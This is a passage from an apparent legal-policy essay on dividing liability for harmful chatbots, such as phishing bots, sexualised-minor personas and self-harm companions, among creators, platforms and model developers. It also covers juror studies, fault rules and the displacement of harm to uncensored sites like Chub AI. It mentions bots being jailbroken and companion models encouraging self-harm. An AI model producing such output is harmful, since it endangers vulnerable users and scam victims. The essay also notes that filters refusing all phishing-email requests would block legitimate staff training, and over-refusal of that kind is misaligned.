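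Australia's eSafety Commissioner is probably the clearest advocate of holding the platform responsible, and doesn't let a service pass its duties to the company that made its model. The platform has the fullest view of the bot, can delete it without affecting other bots, and often profits from its popularity. It can also act before anyone is hurt, whereas the model's developer may need to see a pattern of bad messages first.

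A sensible objection to heavy liability is that it would make platforms delete too much. Zittrain cites legal scholar Assaf Hamdani, who argued that strict liability would make online gatekeepers overcautious. Liability that depends on how closely a platform monitors its content can instead lead it to monitor less. In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as a publisher because it screened users' messages, and acknowledged that Prodigy might respond by becoming more passive. A good rule would therefore protect platforms that test their bots and act on the results, and penalise those that don't test them.

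Blaming the creator is the most intuitive approach, because the creator decided what the bot was for. Punishing the creator also leaves harmless bots alone. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) observes that liability for ordinary generative AI already largely follows the person who uses it. For example, someone who has ChatGPT draft a contract will probably be liable for mistakes in the contract. Chinese courts went further by treating the people who wrote AlienChat's system prompts as producers of its obscene replies.

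But a creator may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. Threatening many such people with prosecution can change little if the government lacks the money to pursue them, as happened with copyright. Zittrain describes a 1997 US law that let prosecutors charge people who shared copyrighted works online even if they made no profit. Congress didn't increase enforcement to match, and the law didn't bring copying back down to its earlier level.

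### Sharing the bill

These arguments are all partly right, so several authors propose dividing responsibility among the parties. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) would allocate it according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. The law review article *Multiple Gatekeepers* compares several gatekeepers to joint wrongdoers and proposes reforms to make them cooperate.

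How the law divides responsibility matters a great deal. Suppose a phishing victim loses $100,000 and nobody can find the bot's creator. A jury assigns 70% of the fault to the creator, 20% to a platform that ignored a report, and 10% to the model developer.

Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the victim gets $30,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $100,000 from either company, which can then try to recover the excess from the others. Some states apply joint liability only to a defendant with most of the fault, which in this example is the missing creator, so the victim would again get $30,000.

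Joint liability protects the victim, but it can make a developer with 10% of the fault pay all the damages. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a narrower version that would apply only to those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care.

They based this proposal partly on an experiment with 199 Americans acting as jurors. Each read two invented cases from a set of four that included a voice-cloning scam and a harmful weight-loss plan. At first the jurors could assign fault to the AI itself, and 36% did. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked the jurors to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company running the AI. Where a juror had blamed the AI, some of its share moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of cases, depending on how the researchers counted.

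That range is wide, and reading a paragraph online is very different from sitting through a trial. But the result is worrying for cases involving companion bots, because the victim is usually also the user, and the injured person loses money if jurors move blame from the AI to either one. In most American states, a victim found 20% at fault would lose at least a fifth of the compensation. In the few states that still deny compensation to any victim who is partly at fault, the same victim would get nothing.

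Nguyen and colleagues would let developers and deployers divide responsibility by contract, because companies can bargain over it. This works less well for wrapper platforms, because a small platform usually accepts the developer's standard terms and may be unable to pay what it promised. Colorado's 2026 law instead divides liability between developers and deployers according to their share of the fault, but only for certain discrimination claims.

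A workable rule for jailbroken bots would make the creator liable for the whole loss and the platform jointly liable if it skipped cheap tests or ignored a clear report. The model developer would share liability only if it kept serving a bot after learning it was jailbroken. Companies would get a safe harbour if they checked their customers and acted quickly once notified.

Companies might do just enough checking to qualify. Hugging Face lets people who upload models require contact details from anyone who wants to download them. But the site doesn't verify those details, so Gorwa and Veale suggest that the requirement could be little more than "friction theatre". A regulator could avoid the same problem with bot platforms by testing a random sample of bots and measuring how long the platform takes to remove the bad ones.

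Exemptions for small companies need care too. An Illinois General Assembly bill would exclude a business from its definition of a deployer if it has fewer than 20 employees or fewer than 10,000 users. That would exempt a local shop with a chatbot, but it could also exempt a site like Civitai, perhaps the largest of its kind, which Gorwa and Veale reported had fewer than ten employees. The number of users is a much better guide to the harm a site can do than the number of employees.

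No method of dividing fault helps a victim if the creator is anonymous and the platform is bankrupt, as Character.AI has been since October 2026. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* suggests supplementing ordinary lawsuits with a pooled fund, modeled on the American vaccine injury fund, which gets its money from a tax on each dose. About 60% of that fund's awards come from settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar levy on access to AI models could pay people hurt by bots, but the rate would have to be higher for careless companies, or the levy would give them no reason to improve.

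### Three bots compared

The right division of responsibility depends on the bot. The table compares a phishing bot on a platform that pays for its model, a sexualised-minor persona on a platform where users supply their own API keys, and a self-harm companion that an app company designed in-house.

| Bot | Layer | Knowledge | Power to stop it | Cost of acting | Harm to lawful users | Ability to pay |
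|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing bot | Developer | Prompt and messages, but not the author | Can block replies or suspend the platform | Low per message | Small, unless it suspends the platform | High |
| | Platform | Prompt, chats and creator's account | Can delete the bot and ban the creator | About a cent per automated test | Small | Varies |
| | Creator | Purpose of the bot | Can withdraw it, but not copies | Almost none | None | Usually low |
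| | App store or card processor | Mostly complaints | Can only drop the platform | High if it investigates | Large | High |
| Sexualised-minor persona | Developer | Messages, perhaps through a middleman | Can block its own model only | Low per message | Small if the filter is accurate | High |
| | Platform | Label, card and chats it relays | Can remove the card, but not downloads | Very low for labelled cards | Small | Often low |
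| | Creator | Purpose of the persona | Can withdraw it, but not copies | Almost none | None | Usually low |
| | Key seller or card processor | Key seller may see messages | Can cut off users or the site | Moderate | Small for one user, large for a site | Varies |
| Self-harm companion | Developer | Prompt and messages, but perhaps not the user's age | Can block replies or suspend the app | Low per message | Some wrongly blocked conversations | High |
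| | App company | Prompt, chats, complaints and perhaps age | Can redesign or withdraw the bot | Testing, age checks and crisis support | Lost privacy and some wrong age estimates | Varies |
| | App store | Age rating and complaints | Can restrict or remove the app | Low | Large if it removes the app | High |

#### The phishing bot

The platform can prevent the harm here with the least effort. It can test the bot, delete it and look for others from the same account without waiting for a complaint.

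The developer's filters are still a useful backup, especially against users who jailbreak a harmless bot. But companies also write fake phishing emails to train their staff, and a model that refused every request for a phishing email would refuse them too. A platform can ask the creator what the bot is for and restrict the bot to verified customers.

If the bot causes a loss, its creator should be liable for all of it. The platform should share that liability if it failed to run a cheap test. The developer would have a weak case for avoiding liability if it knew from its monitoring that nearly every message sent with one system prompt broke the rules and told nobody.

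#### The sexualised-minor persona

A platform where users supply their own API keys may owe the model developer nothing under contract, but it can still prevent the harm most easily. Many of these character cards are labeled as exactly what they are. If OpenAI or Anthropic blocks a persona, the user can switch to another model without leaving the site.

A rule about damages would do little in this case, because nobody can sue on behalf of an invented character. Enforcement therefore depends on regulators and prosecutors, who in some countries have few legal grounds to act against text-only material.

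*Meta and OpenAI have spawned a wave of AI sex companions* (Weiss and Sternlicht, 2024) reports that Chub AI's founder, who uses the name Lore, has defended his site by comparing it to Archive of Our Own, a long-running library of fan fiction. The comparison is partly fair, since adults may lawfully write very disturbing fiction. But unlike an archive of finished stories, a persona generates new scenes for every user who asks.

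Experts also disagree about the effect on real children. Jacob Appel, a psychiatry ethicist at Mount Sinai, told Weiss and Sternlicht that such bots might protect children by giving abusers an alternative, though he thought it was too soon for firm conclusions. Paul Bleakley, a criminologist at the University of New Haven, feared that the bots would make abuse seem more accessible. Little evidence supported either view. A platform can still reasonably ban the personas without waiting for an answer, because lawful users would lose very little.

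If the platform refuses, Gorwa and Veale expect governments to apply pressure through other companies. A business that sells model access to the site's users, such as OpenRouter, handles the messages and can close one account at a time, so it may be a better target than a card network.

#### The self-harm companion

When a bot has no outside creator, the app company wrote its instructions, runs the service and receives the complaints, so it can't claim that a stranger misused its platform. The company should be the first to answer for the harm, whether the bot is harmful because of a jailbreak or because nobody tested how it responds to a suicidal user.

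The developer's share of responsibility should depend on what it knew and how its model behaves. The share should be large if the model regularly encouraged self-harm under an ordinary companion prompt. An app store can help by enforcing an adult age rating, but it has no practical way to judge months of private conversation.

Ability to pay also matters most here, because one serious injury can cost more than a small app company earns. Compulsory insurance would help, and insurers might require testing before covering a companion app.

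### Does the harm just move elsewhere?

Chub AI is the best-documented example of a site that benefited from other companies' restrictions. Lore told Weiss and Sternlicht that he started it because Character.AI wouldn't allow certain content. When it opened in March 2023, people could only share and try out characters, and it made little money. In July it launched a paid chat service using Llama 2, the open-weight model that Meta had just released. By January 2024, Lore put its annualised revenue at over $1 million.

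Chub used its home page to advertise "uncensored alternatives" from $5 a month, with the question "Banned from OpenAI?" The company clearly saw banned users as potential customers, but the advert doesn't show how many it attracted. Lore said another reason for using Llama 2 was that its licence allowed commercial use. Most of the uncensored-bot makers Weiss and Sternlicht interviewed called Llama integral to their work, so many of these services might have appeared even if OpenAI had banned nobody.

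JanitorAI is clearer evidence that enforcement can push a site towards another model. After OpenAI's cease-and-desist letter, the site's administrators had to host a model themselves. Moving to an open-weight model also removes a layer of control. Meta told Weiss and Sternlicht that it could revoke the licences of developers who misused Llama, but gave no examples of doing so.

The US Supreme Court ruled against the file-sharing company Grokster in 2005, but Zittrain writes that the ruling had no practical effect on the distribution and use of such software. Newer programs often had no central website or service for a court to shut down. People who run an open-weight model in SillyTavern on their own computers are similarly hard to reach.

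Studies of social media bans are more encouraging. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) examined Reddit's closure of two hateful forums in 2015. Many of the forums' members left Reddit, and those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. The forums they moved to on Reddit didn't become noticeably more hateful. The study didn't follow people who left for other sites.

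In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2021), Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied two Reddit communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit restricted or banned them. Both became less active and attracted fewer newcomers, but one, a forum for Donald Trump's supporters, also showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation. Bot users may move to another platform more easily than forum members, because a person who wants to chat with a character needs a model but not a community.

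Suppose 1,000 people use a harmful bot and the platform deletes it. If 300 of them find a replacement and use it twice as much as the original, total use falls by 40%. If 600 do so, total use rises by 20%. The platform can't tell which has happened from its own figures, which will look like a complete success in both cases because use of the deleted bot falls to zero.

Displacement is likely to be greatest for the sexualised-minor persona, because its users seek it out and already know how to change models. Graphika's finding that nearly all such characters were on Chub fits this. But eSafety's survey suggests that far fewer children used Chub than Character.AI, so pushing the material onto a smaller site may have kept some children from coming across it.

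Professional criminals will also look for alternatives to a phishing bot, but those can take time and money. Removing XXXGPT's free demonstration from Poe, for example, would have left determined buyers with the paid service, but it would have deterred some people who were only curious.

Enforcement is most likely to reduce harm when the user never wanted the harmful behaviour. A teenager who opened a popular companion app because she was lonely is unlikely to respond to an age check by installing SillyTavern and downloading an open-weight model.
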